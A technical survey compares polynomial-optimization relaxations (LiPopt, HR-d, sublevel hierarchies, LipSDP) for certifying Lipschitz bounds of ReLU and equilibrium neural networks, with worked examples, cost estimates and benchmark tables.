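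The full order-2 relaxation gives 0 here because it multiplies the interval constraint by u. One repair that takes little computation is to add the bounds −3 ≤ z ≤ −1 to the pair {u, z}. Another is to compute such intervals first and fix the derivatives of all neurons that cannot switch. Neither repair helps the two-neuron network around the origin, where both neurons can switch.

### Cubic terms in networks with two hidden layers

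With two hidden layers, the objective consists of terms tᵢuⱼvₖ, one for each path through the network. The first-order matrix contains only averages of products of two variables, so it cannot express the objective. Replacing each product uⱼvₖ with a new variable, as described earlier, would add a row to the full matrix for every pair of neurons.

Chen and colleagues instead add a matrix with three rows for each path:

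| | 1 | tᵢ | uⱼvₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | E[tᵢ] | E[uⱼvₖ] |
| **tᵢ** | E[tᵢ] | E[tᵢ²] | E[tᵢuⱼvₖ] |
| **uⱼvₖ** | E[uⱼvₖ] | E[tᵢuⱼvₖ] | E[uⱼ²vₖ²] |

The full order-2 matrix over the same three variables would have ten rows. For a network with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons, this method needs 16,000 small matrices and 16,400 new unknowns.

HR-1 combines these matrices with the full first-order matrix and the lowest-order form of every other constraint. HR-2 adds second-order matrices on pairs of variables, as before, including the input and output of each first-layer neuron.

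The program as printed in the paper treats E[uⱼ²vₖ²] as a separate unknown without an upper limit, so E[tᵢuⱼvₖ] could also grow without limit. Adding the equation E[uⱼ²vₖ²] = E[uⱼvₖ], which follows from u² = u and v² = v, fixes this.

Even with that equation, the small matrices can be loose, because each one constrains only its own path. An example is the network with four inputs and four neurons from the comparison of LiPopt with the Shor relaxation. Feeding its output into another ReLU leaves the true constant at 6, since the output is never negative. There are 16 paths, each with weight 1 or −1. Setting E[tᵢ] = 0, E[tᵢ²] = 1 and E[uⱼv] = ½ allows E[tᵢuⱼv] to be ½ or −½ on every path independently. If its sign matches the path's weight, each path contributes ½, so both HR-1 and HR-2 give at least 8 on a ball around the origin.

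Chen and colleagues also describe a variant with fewer, larger matrices. It uses one matrix for each neuron k of the second hidden layer, with rows for 1, all the tᵢ and all the products uⱼvₖ. On the example with 16 paths, this restores the Shor certificate, with uⱼv in place of uⱼ, and the bound is exactly 6. For the network with layers of 40, 40 and 10, the variant needs only 10 matrices of 81 rows each but adds 32,000 unknowns. For the digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, it needs 100 matrices of 1,085 rows each and adds about 32.5 million unknowns, while the first version needs 23.5 million small matrices.

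### The sublevel hierarchy

HR-2 raises the order only on certain pairs of variables, and these pairs can be chosen differently. The sublevel hierarchy generalizes this approach to give bounds between those of order d and order d+1. It keeps the order-d relaxation over all variables and adds matrices of order d+1 on small subsets. In the certificates, squares of degree 2d can involve every variable, while squares of degree 2d+2, alone or multiplied by a constraint, can involve only variables from one subset.

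The size of the relaxation depends on the level, which is the number of variables in each subset, and the depth, which is the number of subsets used for each constraint. The method is the relaxation of order d at level 0 and the relaxation of order d+1 when a subset contains all the variables. Starting from order 1, each subset at level 4, 6 or 8 adds a matrix with 15, 28 or 45 rows, respectively. HR-2 for one hidden layer is the special case with level 2 and depth 1 for the constraints that fit in a pair of variables, and level 0 for z = Wx + b.

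The choice of subsets can matter more than their size. On the two-neuron network, the pairs {xᵢ, tᵢ} and {uⱼ, zⱼ} leave the bound at 1 + √2. The four pairs {tᵢ, uⱼ} have equally small matrices and give the true constant, 2. On such a pair, order 2 can use the identity

(1 − t)u = ½u²(1 − t)² + ½u²(1 − t²),

which holds when u² = u and proves that (1 − t)u is nonnegative. Similar identities cover the other products of a factor 1 ± t with u or 1 − u. LiPopt-2 proved the bound 2 for this network from just such products.

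For any network with one hidden layer, adding all pairs {tᵢ, uⱼ} to the first-order relaxation therefore gives a bound at least as good as both the Shor relaxation and LiPopt-2. For the digit classifier, this adds 392,000 matrices with 6 rows each. The published rule for networks selects these pairs at level 2, provided the rule's depth parameter equals the number of neurons. The equations u² = u must also apply within each pair.

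Larger subsets are too numerous to compare. With 80 variables, there are about 29 billion subsets at level 8. Chen and colleagues know of no algorithm that guarantees the best choice, so they consider only runs of consecutive variables. They choose among these at random, in variable order, or by solving the first-order relaxation and preferring subsets with large moments.

They compared eight rules on two instances of Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The random rule gave the best bound in four of the eight settings, more often than any other, and the rule based on moments never did. For networks they used the ordered rule, which groups tₖ with consecutive neurons. This rule ignores the weights, even though they determine which products matter most. They acknowledge that the extra freedom makes the method harder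 to tune.

An earlier scheme for electrical power networks uses order 2 on cliques below a size threshold and order 1 on the rest. On a wide, fully connected neural network, every clique exceeds any computationally practical threshold, so the scheme reduces to the first-order relaxation.

### Networks defined by an equation

A deep equilibrium network replaces a stack of layers with one equation, z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b), where x is the input and the solution z is the hidden state. The output is c·z. In a monotone equilibrium network, the matrix W satisfies v·(v − Wv) ≥ m|v|² for some m > 0 and every vector v, which ensures that each input has exactly one solution z.

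*Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2021) describes these networks with polynomial constraints and derives semidefinite programs from them. The programs certify robustness, bound the Lipschitz constant, and track how an ellipsoid of uncertain inputs spreads to the outputs.

The implicit equation is no obstacle, because the polynomial description of the ReLU does not require its input to be known in advance. Applied to each entry, it reads

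z ≥ 0, z ≥ Wz + Ux + b and z(z − Wz − Ux − b) = 0.

These constraints are quadratic even though z appears on both sides. A Lipschitz problem follows from differentiating the equation. If the input moves in direction t, the state moves at a rate r that satisfies

r = u(Wr + Ut),

where the product with u is again entrywise and u holds the ReLU derivatives, which the usual constraints link to Wz + Ux + b. The problem is to maximize c·r subject to t² ≤ 1. Every polynomial in it has degree at most 2, so the cubic terms of ordinary two-layer networks do not arise.

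The network z = ReLU(−z + x) is simple enough to check by hand. Its solution is z = x/2 for positive x and z = 0 for negative x, so its Lipschitz constant is ½. The rate equation r = u(−r + t) gives r = t/2 when u = 1 and r = 0 when u = 0, so the maximum is also ½.

Monotonicity also keeps the problem bounded, which is required for the moment hierarchy to converge. Each entry of r is either 0 or equal to the same entry of Wr + Ut, so r·(r − Wr) = r·Ut. By monotonicity, the left side is at least m|r|², which gives |r| ≤ |Ut|/m.

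Chen and colleagues report that their semidefinite models outperform earlier methods for certifying monotone equilibrium networks. Magron and Wang add that the HR-d approach also applies to these networks.

### Fewer monomials and cheaper solvers

Term sparsity groups monomials rather than variables, which correlative sparsity groups. The TSSOS method, which Magron and Wang develop in their book, builds a graph whose nodes are the monomials labeling the rows of the moment matrix. An edge joins two monomials if their product appears in the problem or is a square. After adding edges to split long cycles, the method keeps one block of the matrix for each group of mutually joined monomials.

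For the two-neuron network whose variables are all ±1, the objective is t1 + ½(t1s1 + t1s2 + t2s1 − t2s2). The first-order moment matrix has five rows, and the method can replace it with smaller matrices for the blocks {1, t1}, {t1, s1, s2} and {t2, s1, s2}. The bound remains 1 + √2, because each of the three squares in the Shor certificate involves entries from only one block.

The saving is smaller for a fully connected layer because every tᵢ multiplies every derivative. In the digit classifier, 784 blocks of 502 rows would replace one matrix of 1,285 rows. The link constraints add more products of derivatives and inputs.

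Chen and colleagues compared the sublevel hierarchy with bounds from combined correlative and term sparsity on ten Max-Cut instances. At level 8, the sublevel bounds were 4.5% to 8.1% lower (tighter) on all ten. Those graphs are very sparse, so the comparison is weak evidence about dense networks.

SDSOS certificates, which Chen and colleagues mention as a weaker alternative, take less computation. They allow only squares with at most two terms, so small second-order cone constraints replace the large matrix condition. On the two-neuron network at order 1, SDSOS gives a bound of 3, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients 1, ½, ½, ½ and ½. The Shor certificate gives a better bound because two of its squares have three terms each.

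Constant-trace methods change the solver and leave the relaxation as it is. In the box formulation with variables of ±1, the N diagonal entries of the first-order matrix M add up to N. Let C be the symmetric matrix of the objective's coefficients, so that E[p] is the sum of the entrywise products of C and M. Then for any numbers y₁, …, y_N,

E[p] ≤ y₁ + … + y_N + N·λmax(C − diag(y)),

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. Minimizing the right side over y gives the Shor bound. For the two-neuron network, y = 0 already gives 5·√0.375, about 3.06, and the best y gives 1 + √2.

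Every choice of y gives a certified bound, so the solver can stop at any time. Each step mainly requires finding one eigenvalue, which iterative methods can do using only products of C with vectors, whereas an interior-point step has to factorize large matrices. In the digit classifier, one such product takes about 784,000 multiplications, because each of the 392,000 scaled network weights appears twice in the symmetric matrix C.

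The input-linked formulation does not have a constant trace because E[xᵢ²] can vary. Centring the input and adding a slack variable qᵢ for each coordinate, with xᵢ² + qᵢ² = ε², makes the trace constant again at order 1.

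## What does a higher relaxation order gain, and what does it cost?

The measurements in this section date from 2020 and 2021, and all the bounds are for the maximum norm. Latorre and colleagues ran their experiments on a quad-core machine with 16 GB of memory, and Chen and colleagues used a laptop with 8 GB. Both groups sampled 50,000 random inputs to compute the lower bound.

### A pruned network, where one more degree pays

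Latorre and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. They removed 95% of the weights through pruning and further training, with no loss of test accuracy. The bounds are for one output, the score for label 8.

| Method | Bound | Excess over the sampled lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled lower bound | 84.2 | |
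| LiPopt-4 | 88.3 | 4.9% |
| LiPopt-3 | 94.6 | 12.4% |
| Shor relaxation of the box formulation | 98.8 | 17.3% |
| Product of layer norms | 691.5 | 721% |

The true constant lies between 84.2 and 88.3, so degree 4 determines it to within 5%. Degree 3, the lowest possible for two hidden layers, provides most of the benefit. Replacing the layer product with LiPopt-3 makes the certified radius for a given margin 7.3 times as large, and LiPopt-4 increases it by another 7%. Latorre and colleagues do not report solving times for this network.

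### Density decides between linear and semidefinite bounds

Chen and colleagues generated random networks with 80 inputs and 80 neurons. The nonzero weights lie in a band around the diagonal of the weight matrix, and a larger "sparsity" s means a wider band. In the paper's 4-by-4 example, sparsity 4 gives three nonzero diagonals. If the same rule holds for larger matrices, about a quarter of the entries in an 80-by-80 matrix are still zero at sparsity 80.

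Each row of the table gives global bounds for one random network, computed on the ball of radius 10. The times include solving the program but not building it.

| s | Sampled lower bound | HR-2 | LiPopt-3 | LiPopt-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.45 (3.1 s) | 1.55 (2.4 s) | 1.43 (128 s) |
| 40 | 1.56 | 2.05 (7.8 s) | 2.86 (10.4 s) | out of memory |
| 60 | 1.65 | 2.41 (8.6 s) | 3.85 (21.0 s) | out of memory |
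| 80 | 1.86 | 2.68 (9.8 s) | 4.68 (71.5 s) | out of memory |

HR-2 stays between 1.3 and 1.5 times the sampled lower bound at every density, while LiPopt-3 rises from 1.5 to 2.5 times that bound. The two methods are too close to rank in the first row, and LiPopt-3 is slightly ahead at sparsities 10 and 20 when results are averaged over ten networks.

The likely cause is cancellation. When every neuron is connected to every input, each entry of the gradient sums many weights of both signs, and no activation pattern can make them all add in the same direction. The full first-order matrix in HR-2 allows squares of expressions that contain all the neurons, and these squares can prove the cancellation. Each product in LiPopt-3 contains at most three variables. In a sparse network few neurons share an input, so there is less cancellation for LiPopt-3 to miss.

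The memory failures result from the size of the linear programs. For a fully connected network of this size, LiPopt's cliques allow about 2.8 million products at degree 3 and about 146 million at degree 4. HR-2 needs one matrix with 321 rows and 160 matrices with 6 rows each, at any density.

### Two hidden layers

The trade-off changes with a second hidden layer. Chen and colleagues also tested networks with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons, again with one random network per row.

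| s | Sampled lower bound | HR-1 | LiPopt-3 | LiPopt-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.50 (271 s) | 0.56 (3.8 s) | 0.29 (322 s) |
| 40 | 0.48 | 1.16 (166 s) | 1.68 (4.8 s) | 0.85 (28,034 s) |
| 60 | 0.61 | 1.82 (175 s) | 3.01 (7.9 s) | out of memory |
| 80 | 0.62 | 2.05 (174 s) | 3.57 (6.3 s) | out of memory |

At sparsity 20, LiPopt-4 gives a bound 42% lower than HR-1's in about the same time. At sparsity 40, its bound is 27% lower, but the solver takes almost eight hours instead of under three minutes.

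With two hidden layers, HR-1 is slower and gives looser bounds than HR-2 did with one. Much of the extra time comes from the 16,000 small matrices, one for each path through the network. These matrices also capture only part of the cancellation between paths, which loosens the bounds. On the smallest of these networks, with 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 10 units, even HR-2 gave worse bounds on average than LiPopt-3. With 20 or more inputs and sparsity above 10, HR-2 gave tighter bounds than LiPopt-3.

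### Why order 2 adds little globally on small networks

For random networks with one hidden layer, Chen and colleagues found that HR-2 and the Shor relaxation gave nearly the same global bounds. They attributed this to the small size of the networks, but the geometry of the first layer may explain it more specifically.

Suppose the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, as 80 random vectors in 80 dimensions almost always are. The equation Wx = −b then has a solution x*, a network input at which every neuron's input is zero. If x* lies in the ball of radius 10, the pseudo-moments can place x at x* and every z at 0. Every constraint that links a derivative to its neuron's input then becomes 0 ≥ 0, at any order d. The remaining pseudo-moments, those of t and u, only have to satisfy the Shor relaxation of the box formulation, so HR-d gives the same bound as that relaxation. The Shor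 relaxation of the input-linked problem always lies between HR-d and the box version, so it also gives this bound.

The link doesn't help here because every activation pattern occurs somewhere near x*, so the true constant equals the maximum over the box. The remaining error comes from the products of t and u, which HR-d treats at order 1 however large d is.

A small ball seldom contains such a point. Within radius 0.1, each neuron's input stays in a short interval, and the order-2 conditions on the pair {u, z} can exclude combinations that order 1 allows, as in the earlier example of a neuron that is always off. On Chen and colleagues' random networks with one hidden layer and sparsity above 40, HR-2 gave strictly tighter local bounds than the Shor relaxation and took about five times as long. With two hidden layers, it improved on HR-1 at the same sparsity levels and took about three times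 as long.

Narrowing the box with interval bounds gives some of this local gain without raising the relaxation order. Latorre and colleagues did this with LiPopt-3 on 15 random networks per setting, and the local bounds were clearly below the global ones.

### A trained network without pruning

The largest fully connected network in these experiments is an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs and 500 neurons, from earlier work by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang. Chen and colleagues bounded its score for label 2.

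| Region | Sampled lower bound | HR-2 | Shor relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global (radius 10) | 9.69 | 14.56 in 12,246 s | 17.85 in 2,869 s |
| Local (radius 0.1) | 8.20 | 12.70 in 20,596 s | 16.07 in 4,217 s |

HR-2 lowers the Shor bound by 18% globally and by 21% locally, but the global bound takes 3.4 hours instead of 48 minutes, and the local one 5.7 hours instead of 70 minutes. Order 2 improves the global bound on this network, unlike on the small random ones. Since the two global bounds differ, the argument about x* implies that no input within the ball of radius 10 can bring all 500 neurons to zero at once.

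LiPopt-3 ran out of memory in both cases. Its cliques allow about 1.9 billion products for a network of this shape, and storing one double-precision number for each would take 15 GB, almost twice the laptop's memory.

The complete order-2 relaxation is far beyond any of these programs. With the same 2,568 variables as HR-2, its moment matrix would have

(2,570 × 2,569) / 2 = 3,301,165 rows.

In double precision that matrix takes up about 87 terabytes, while HR-2's first-order matrix takes 53 megabytes.

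### From bounds to certified inputs

A tighter bound is useful to the extent that it certifies more inputs. Chen and colleagues tested this on a two-class problem with 80-dimensional inputs. Half of the 20,000 training points lie near a sphere of radius 1 and half near a sphere of radius 2. The trained network has 80 neurons and one output, whose sign gives the class. If L bounds the Lipschitz constant over the region, no change of size ε can flip the sign of an output larger than εL in absolute value.

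Chen and colleagues computed one bound on the ball of radius 3 around the origin and applied it to a million random points within radius 2.9, because computing a separate local bound for each point would require solving a program for each. The table shows the share of those points that each method certifies.

| ε | HR-2 | LiPopt-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87.5% | 69.0% |
| 0.02 | 75.0% | 37.8% |
| 0.03 | 62.5% | 4.8% |
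| 0.05 | 37.2% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.1% | 0% |

The paper does not list the two Lipschitz bounds, but the shares of certified points give their approximate ratio, because whether a point passes depends only on the product of ε and L. LiPopt-3 certifies 37.8% at ε = 0.02 and HR-2 certifies 37.2% at ε = 0.05, so the LiPopt-3 bound must be about 2.5 times the HR-2 bound. The other rows are consistent with this. The ratio was only 1.75 on the random network with sparsity 80.

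These shares are weak evidence about robustness on the training data. If the test points are uniform in the box, they typically lie at a Euclidean distance of about 15 from the origin, while the training points lie at distances of about 1 and 2.

Chen and colleagues tested HR-2 on real images from MNIST. With ten classes, a certificate needs a Lipschitz bound for the difference between each pair of scores, so there are 45 constants to compute. They computed each one on the ball of radius 2 around the all-zero image. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so this ball contains every image, even after any of the changes tested. The bounds range from 7.36 to 10.23. These bounds certify 98.8% of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.01, 90.2% at ε = 0.05 and 67.6% at ε = 0.1. The gain is small at ε = 0.1, where the method of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang certified 65%. If each constant took as long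 as the global bound for label 2, all 45 would take more than six days, but they could then be used for any number of images.

Bounding the score differences directly contributes a lot to these shares. The alternative is to bound each score separately and add the two bounds, but the bound for label 2 alone is already 14.56 on the larger ball and 12.70 on the smaller one, which is more than the bound for any difference.

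### Partial steps between order 1 and order 2

The sublevel hierarchy raises the order on chosen subsets of variables. Chen and colleagues tested it in 2021 on random networks with one hidden layer and as many neurons as inputs, using a laptop with 32 GB of memory. They used one subset of up to eight variables for each constraint.

| Neurons | Region | Lower bound | Shor relaxation | Level 8 | Share of gap closed |
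|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Global | 0.38 | 0.44 (0.02 s) | 0.38 (7 s) | 100% |
| 20 | Global | 2.68 | 2.88 (1.2 s) | 2.75 (61 s) | 65% |
| 40 | Global | 7.40 | 9.07 (33 s) | 8.78 (334 s) | 17% |
| 5 | Local | 0.247 | 0.251 (0.04 s) | 0.247 (7 s) | 100% |
| 20 | Local | 1.73 | 2.23 (4.2 s) | 2.19 (83 s) | 8% |
| 40 | Local | 5.02 | 7.30 (144 s) | 7.07 (254 s) | 10% |

The gain shrinks quickly as the network grows because of how the rule chooses subsets. With one subset per constraint, the rule groups each tₖ with the first seven neurons, and the subsets for the other constraints contain no t. In a network with five neurons, every product of a t and a derivative falls inside some subset. With 40 neurons, the order-2 conditions cover only 7 of the 40 derivatives that multiply each tₖ. More subsets would cover the rest but would add more matrices.

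The programs also take longer to solve than their size suggests, because the cliques overlap almost completely and the solver has to keep their shared entries equal. Chen and colleagues found, for example, that splitting the first-order relaxation of a 100-node Max-Cut problem into 13 overlapping cliques raised the solving time from 10 to 139 seconds and left the bound unchanged.

They conclude from the larger local gaps that local constants are harder to estimate than global ones. This conflicts less with the 2020 results than it may seem, because the earlier paper compared HR-2 with the Shor relaxation, while the sublevel paper measures the distance to a lower bound. The sublevel program also has no separate variable z for a neuron's input, so it lacks the pairs {u, z} that give HR-2 its advantage in small balls.

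### How to read the gap to a sampled lower bound

A small gap between the upper bound and the sampled lower bound, like the 5% gap on the pruned network, nearly determines the Lipschitz constant. A large gap doesn't show which bound is far from the true value. For the 784–500 network, the HR-2 bound could be exact or 50% too high.

Sampling can badly underestimate the Lipschitz constant of even a small network. For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x1 + … + x10 − 9) with every input between 0 and 1. The gradient is a vector of ten ones where the neuron is on, so the true constant is 10. But the neuron is on only in one corner of the input cube, and that corner has volume 1/10!, or about one part in 3.6 million. A sample of 50,000 uniform points misses it with a probability of almost 99%. The sampled lower bound is then 0, and the ratio of the upper bound to it is infinite even if the upper bound is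 exactly 10.

The problem gets worse as networks get wider. If x* lies in the ball, a random network with 80 inputs and 80 neurons has 2⁸⁰ activation patterns, and 50,000 samples can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The growing gaps in the tables may come partly from weaker sampling and partly from looser relaxations, and the experiments cannot separate the two.

A directed search gives a better lower bound for one hidden layer. For fixed derivatives, the best t matches the signs of the gradient. For fixed t, the best derivatives turn on exactly the neurons whose terms in p are positive. Alternating between these two steps never lowers p and ends at an activation pattern with a locally largest gradient. A small linear program then checks whether some input in the region produces this pattern. If one does, and every neuron's input is nonzero there, the gradient's dual norm is a valid lower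 bound.

### How high would the order have to go?

Convergence can be slow in general. For the polynomial x(1−x) on the interval from 0 to 1, the linear hierarchy at an even degree k gives the bound k/(4(k−1)). This exceeds the true maximum of ¼ by 1/(4(k−1)), so halving the error requires roughly doubling the degree.

Norm-gradient polynomials for the maximum norm behave better, since the linear hierarchy without cliques is exact by degree n, the number of variables. With cliques that have the running intersection property, the hierarchy is exact by degree s, the number of variables in the largest clique. At that degree, the program includes a product for each corner of each clique's box, such as x1(1−x2)x3, which equals 1 at that corner and 0 at the others. For each clique, the pseudo-averages of these products are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution on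 the corners. Neighbouring cliques agree on the variables they share, so by the running intersection property these distributions can be joined into one over all the variables. The average of p under this distribution cannot exceed the maximum of p, so the bound is exact. The same argument makes the sparse semidefinite hierarchy exact by order s when every variable is 1 or −1.

For a fully connected hidden layer of 100 neurons on 784 inputs, each clique can consist of one tₖ and all 100 derivatives. The relaxation is then guaranteed to be exact by degree 101 instead of 884. A relaxation of that degree is still far too large to solve, since each clique has 2¹⁰¹ corners. The guarantee fails for HR-d, as in the two-neuron example.

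Better solvers could make order 1 much faster. All these results come from general-purpose commercial solvers, Gurobi for the linear programs and Mosek for the semidefinite ones. Latorre and colleagues propose low-memory Frank–Wolfe methods as alternatives, which build up a solution from simple steps. They also propose splitting the network into parts and using the symmetries that shared weights create in convolutional layers.

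The complete order-2 relaxation of the 784–500 network would be hard to solve even with a solver that never stores the whole matrix. A matrix with 3.3 million rows and rank 10 fits into about 264 megabytes as a product of two thin factors. But entries that stand for the same monomial must be equal, which gives about 3.6 trillion equations at order 2.

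## How do these bounds compare with LipSDP?

LiPopt and HR-d bound the network's gradient, while LipSDP compares the outputs at two inputs and never forms the gradient. LipSDP still relaxes the same box formulation. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues designed it for the Euclidean norm and for activation functions with known slope limits (*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, 2019).

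### From slope limits to a semidefinite program

Take two inputs to the network. For one neuron, let Δz be the difference between its two inputs and Δφ the difference between its two outputs. An activation function has slope limits 0 and 1 if Δφ = sΔz for some s between 0 and 1, whatever the two inputs are. The ReLU, tanh and softplus all have this property. Since s(1−s) is never negative,

Δφ(Δz − Δφ) = s(1−s)(Δz)² ≥ 0.

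For general limits α and β, the inequality is (Δφ − αΔz)(βΔz − Δφ) ≥ 0. Tighter limits can give a tighter bound. Fazlyab and colleagues give the sigmoid the limits 0 and 1, but Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, note that its slope never exceeds ¼. With one hidden layer, using ¼ instead of 1 as the upper limit divides the bound by 4.

Now let f(x) = c·φ(Wx + b) have one hidden layer. Let d be the difference between the two network inputs and q the vector of all the Δφ. Both inputs share the same bias, so it cancels, and neuron j has Δz = wⱼ·d, where wⱼ is its row of W. The output changes by c·q. LipSDP looks for a number ρ and one multiplier λⱼ ≥ 0 per neuron such that

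ρ|d|² − (c·q)² − Σⱼ 2λⱼqⱼ(wⱼ·d − qⱼ) ≥ 0 for all vectors d and q.

For any actual pair of inputs, the sum is nonnegative, so (c·q)² is at most ρ|d|² and √ρ is a certified upper bound on the Euclidean Lipschitz constant.

Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers λ. The left side is quadratic in d and q, and it is nonnegative everywhere exactly when the matrix with rows (ρI, −WᵀΛ) and (−ΛW, 2Λ − ccᵀ) is positive semidefinite. Every entry is linear in ρ and λ, so minimizing ρ is a semidefinite program.

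For the two-neuron network, ρ = 4 and λ1 = λ2 = 2 satisfy the condition because

4(d1² + d2²) − (q1+q2)² = 4q1(d1+d2−q1) + 4q2(d1−d2−q2) + (2d1−q1−q2)² + (2d2−q1+q2)² + (q1−q2)².

The bound is therefore 2. The gradient (2, 0) has length 2, so this is also the true Euclidean constant.

With more layers, the differences in one layer's outputs are the differences in the next layer's inputs. If r holds the output differences of a second hidden layer, neuron k of that layer satisfies rₖ(w′ₖ·q − rₖ) ≥ 0, where w′ₖ is its row of W₂. Each neuron has its own multiplier, and the matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron. If the network has several outputs, the same program bounds the Euclidean length of the whole output change. The Lipschitz constant of the difference between any two class scores is then at most √2 times that bound, so one program covers all pairs of classes.

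### One multiplier per layer, per neuron or per pair

Fazlyab and colleagues describe three variants. LipSDP-Neuron is the version above. LipSDP-Layer uses a single multiplier for each layer, which makes the program smaller and the bound looser. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons to try to tighten the bound.

The loss from sharing a multiplier depends on how the weights are scaled. The two-neuron network computes the same function when written as ReLU(10x1+10x2)/10 + ReLU(x1−x2). LipSDP-Neuron still gives a bound of 2, because λ1 can adjust to the new scale, but the LipSDP-Layer bound rises from 2 to about 7.85.

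Fazlyab and colleagues timed the first two variants on a nine-core machine with 16 GB of memory.

| Network | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, 500 neurons | 5.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 1 hidden layer, 3,000 neurons | 735 s | 473 s |
| 100 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 136 s | 40 s |
| 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 708 s | 216 s |

The bounds in the last two rows come from splitting each network into pieces of five layers, bounding each piece separately and multiplying the results. Each cut brings back some of the looseness of the layer product.

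LipSDP-Network is wrong. For each pair of neurons i and j, it assumes the inequality

(qᵢ − qⱼ)((Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ) − (qᵢ − qⱼ)) ≥ 0.

The slope limits do justify an inequality of this form for the neurons' values at a single input, since the two neurons then supply two points on the same curve. They do not justify it for differences between two inputs. Pauli and colleagues give a counterexample with two ReLU neurons. The first neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1, so Δz = (1.5, 1) and q = (0, 1). The left side is −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (The scaling in their paper doubles this to −3. They print −2, but only the sign matters.)

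The error can produce a false certificate. Pauli and colleagues use the network tanh(x+1) − tanh(x−1) − ½ as an example. Its two neurons have equal input weights, so Δz1 = Δz2 and the assumed inequality reduces to −(q1−q2)² ≥ 0. That would force q1 = q2 and make the output constant. The program therefore accepts every positive ρ, even though the network has slope −0.93 at x = 1.

This undermines some published numbers. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) report in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* that their estimates fall by at least a factor of ten as they couple more neurons, but they added a footnote after publication saying that, in general, only the uncoupled version certifies the constant. For the same reason, Fazlyab and colleagues' statement that the coupled bounds almost match the lower bound no longer shows that those bounds are nearly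 tight.

Their comparison for LipSDP-Neuron also needs a correction. On MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers, they found its bounds tighter than those of two earlier methods, and concluded that the true constants lie very close to a "naive lower bound", the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. That norm is the size of the gradient when every neuron has slope 1, but some networks have no input where this happens. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its true constant is 1, but the product is 2. The norm is therefore a lower bound on the box formulation's value, and a bound close to the norm is weak evidence about the true constant.

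### LipSDP as a Shor relaxation

Consider the problem that the LipSDP certificate addresses:

maximize (c·q)² subject to |d|² ≤ 1 and qⱼ(wⱼ·d − qⱼ) ≥ 0 for every neuron j.

The constraint on qⱼ holds exactly when qⱼ = uⱼ(wⱼ·d) for some uⱼ between 0 and 1. Substituting this turns c·q into the norm-gradient polynomial, with d as the test direction t. The maximum is therefore the square of the box formulation's value for the Euclidean norm.

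Its Shor relaxation maximizes E[(c·q)²] over first-order pseudo-moments, subject to E[|d|²] ≤ 1 and E[qⱼ(wⱼ·d − qⱼ)] ≥ 0. Applying E to the LipSDP inequality gives

E[(c·q)²] ≤ ρE[|d|²] − Σⱼ 2λⱼE[qⱼ(wⱼ·d − qⱼ)] ≤ ρ,

so every LipSDP certificate bounds the relaxation. The two programs are duals of each other. Their optimal values agree whenever each neuron has a nonzero incoming weight, because some pseudo-moments then satisfy all the inequalities strictly.

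The same derivation works at any depth. A second hidden layer adds the variables r and the constraints rₖ(w′ₖ·q − rₖ) ≥ 0. The problem stays quadratic, whereas the norm-gradient polynomial gains a degree with every layer. For the digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron needs one matrix with 1,184 rows and 401 unknowns. For the same network, the first version of HR-d needs 23.5 million small matrices for the cubic terms. LipSDP avoids these matrices because q already contains the product of each derivative with the signal that reaches the neuron.

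With one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron gives the same value as the Shor relaxation of the box formulation in t and u, if both use the Euclidean norm. Both relaxations replace variables with vectors, and we let zⱼ be the vector that replaces wⱼ·d. The LipSDP constraint confines the vector qⱼ to a ball whose diameter runs from 0 to zⱼ. For a unit vector e, the largest value of cⱼ(e·qⱼ) over this ball is ½cⱼ(e·zⱼ) + ½|cⱼ||zⱼ|. In the Shor relaxation, neuron j contributes ½cⱼ zⱼ·(e + bⱼ), where bⱼ can be any unit vector, and maximizing over bⱼ gives the same value.

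This equality limits the error. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (2022) uses the little Grothendieck inequality, under which a semidefinite relaxation of this type overestimates the squared maximum by a factor of at most π/2. For networks with one hidden layer, the LipSDP-Neuron bound is therefore at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the box formulation's value. The argument does not extend to deeper networks.

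The guarantee refers to the box value, which ignores the biases and can be far from the true constant. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) constructs networks with one input and d hidden neurons whose true constant ranges from 0 to order d when only the biases change. LipSDP gives all of them the same bound, which must cover the worst case. The slope limits do capture some cancellation. For φ(2x) − φ(x), a bound that allows slopes between −1 and 1 must be at least 3, and restricting the slopes to between 0 and 1 lowers this minimum to 2. If φ is the ReLU, the true constant is 1, because both neurons switch at the same point.

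### Changing the norm

For the two-neuron network, LipSDP gives a bound of 2. Converting this bound to the maximum norm multiplies it by √2, the square root of the input dimension, which gives about 2.83. The Shor relaxation for the maximum norm gives 2.41, and the true constant is 2.

Latorre and colleagues wanted maximum-norm bounds, which LipSDP does not supply directly, so they converted its bounds. For one hidden layer, they reportedly found the converted bounds too large to plot next to LiPopt's. The comparison is useful for choosing a maximum-norm bound, but its result depends as much on the conversion as on LipSDP.

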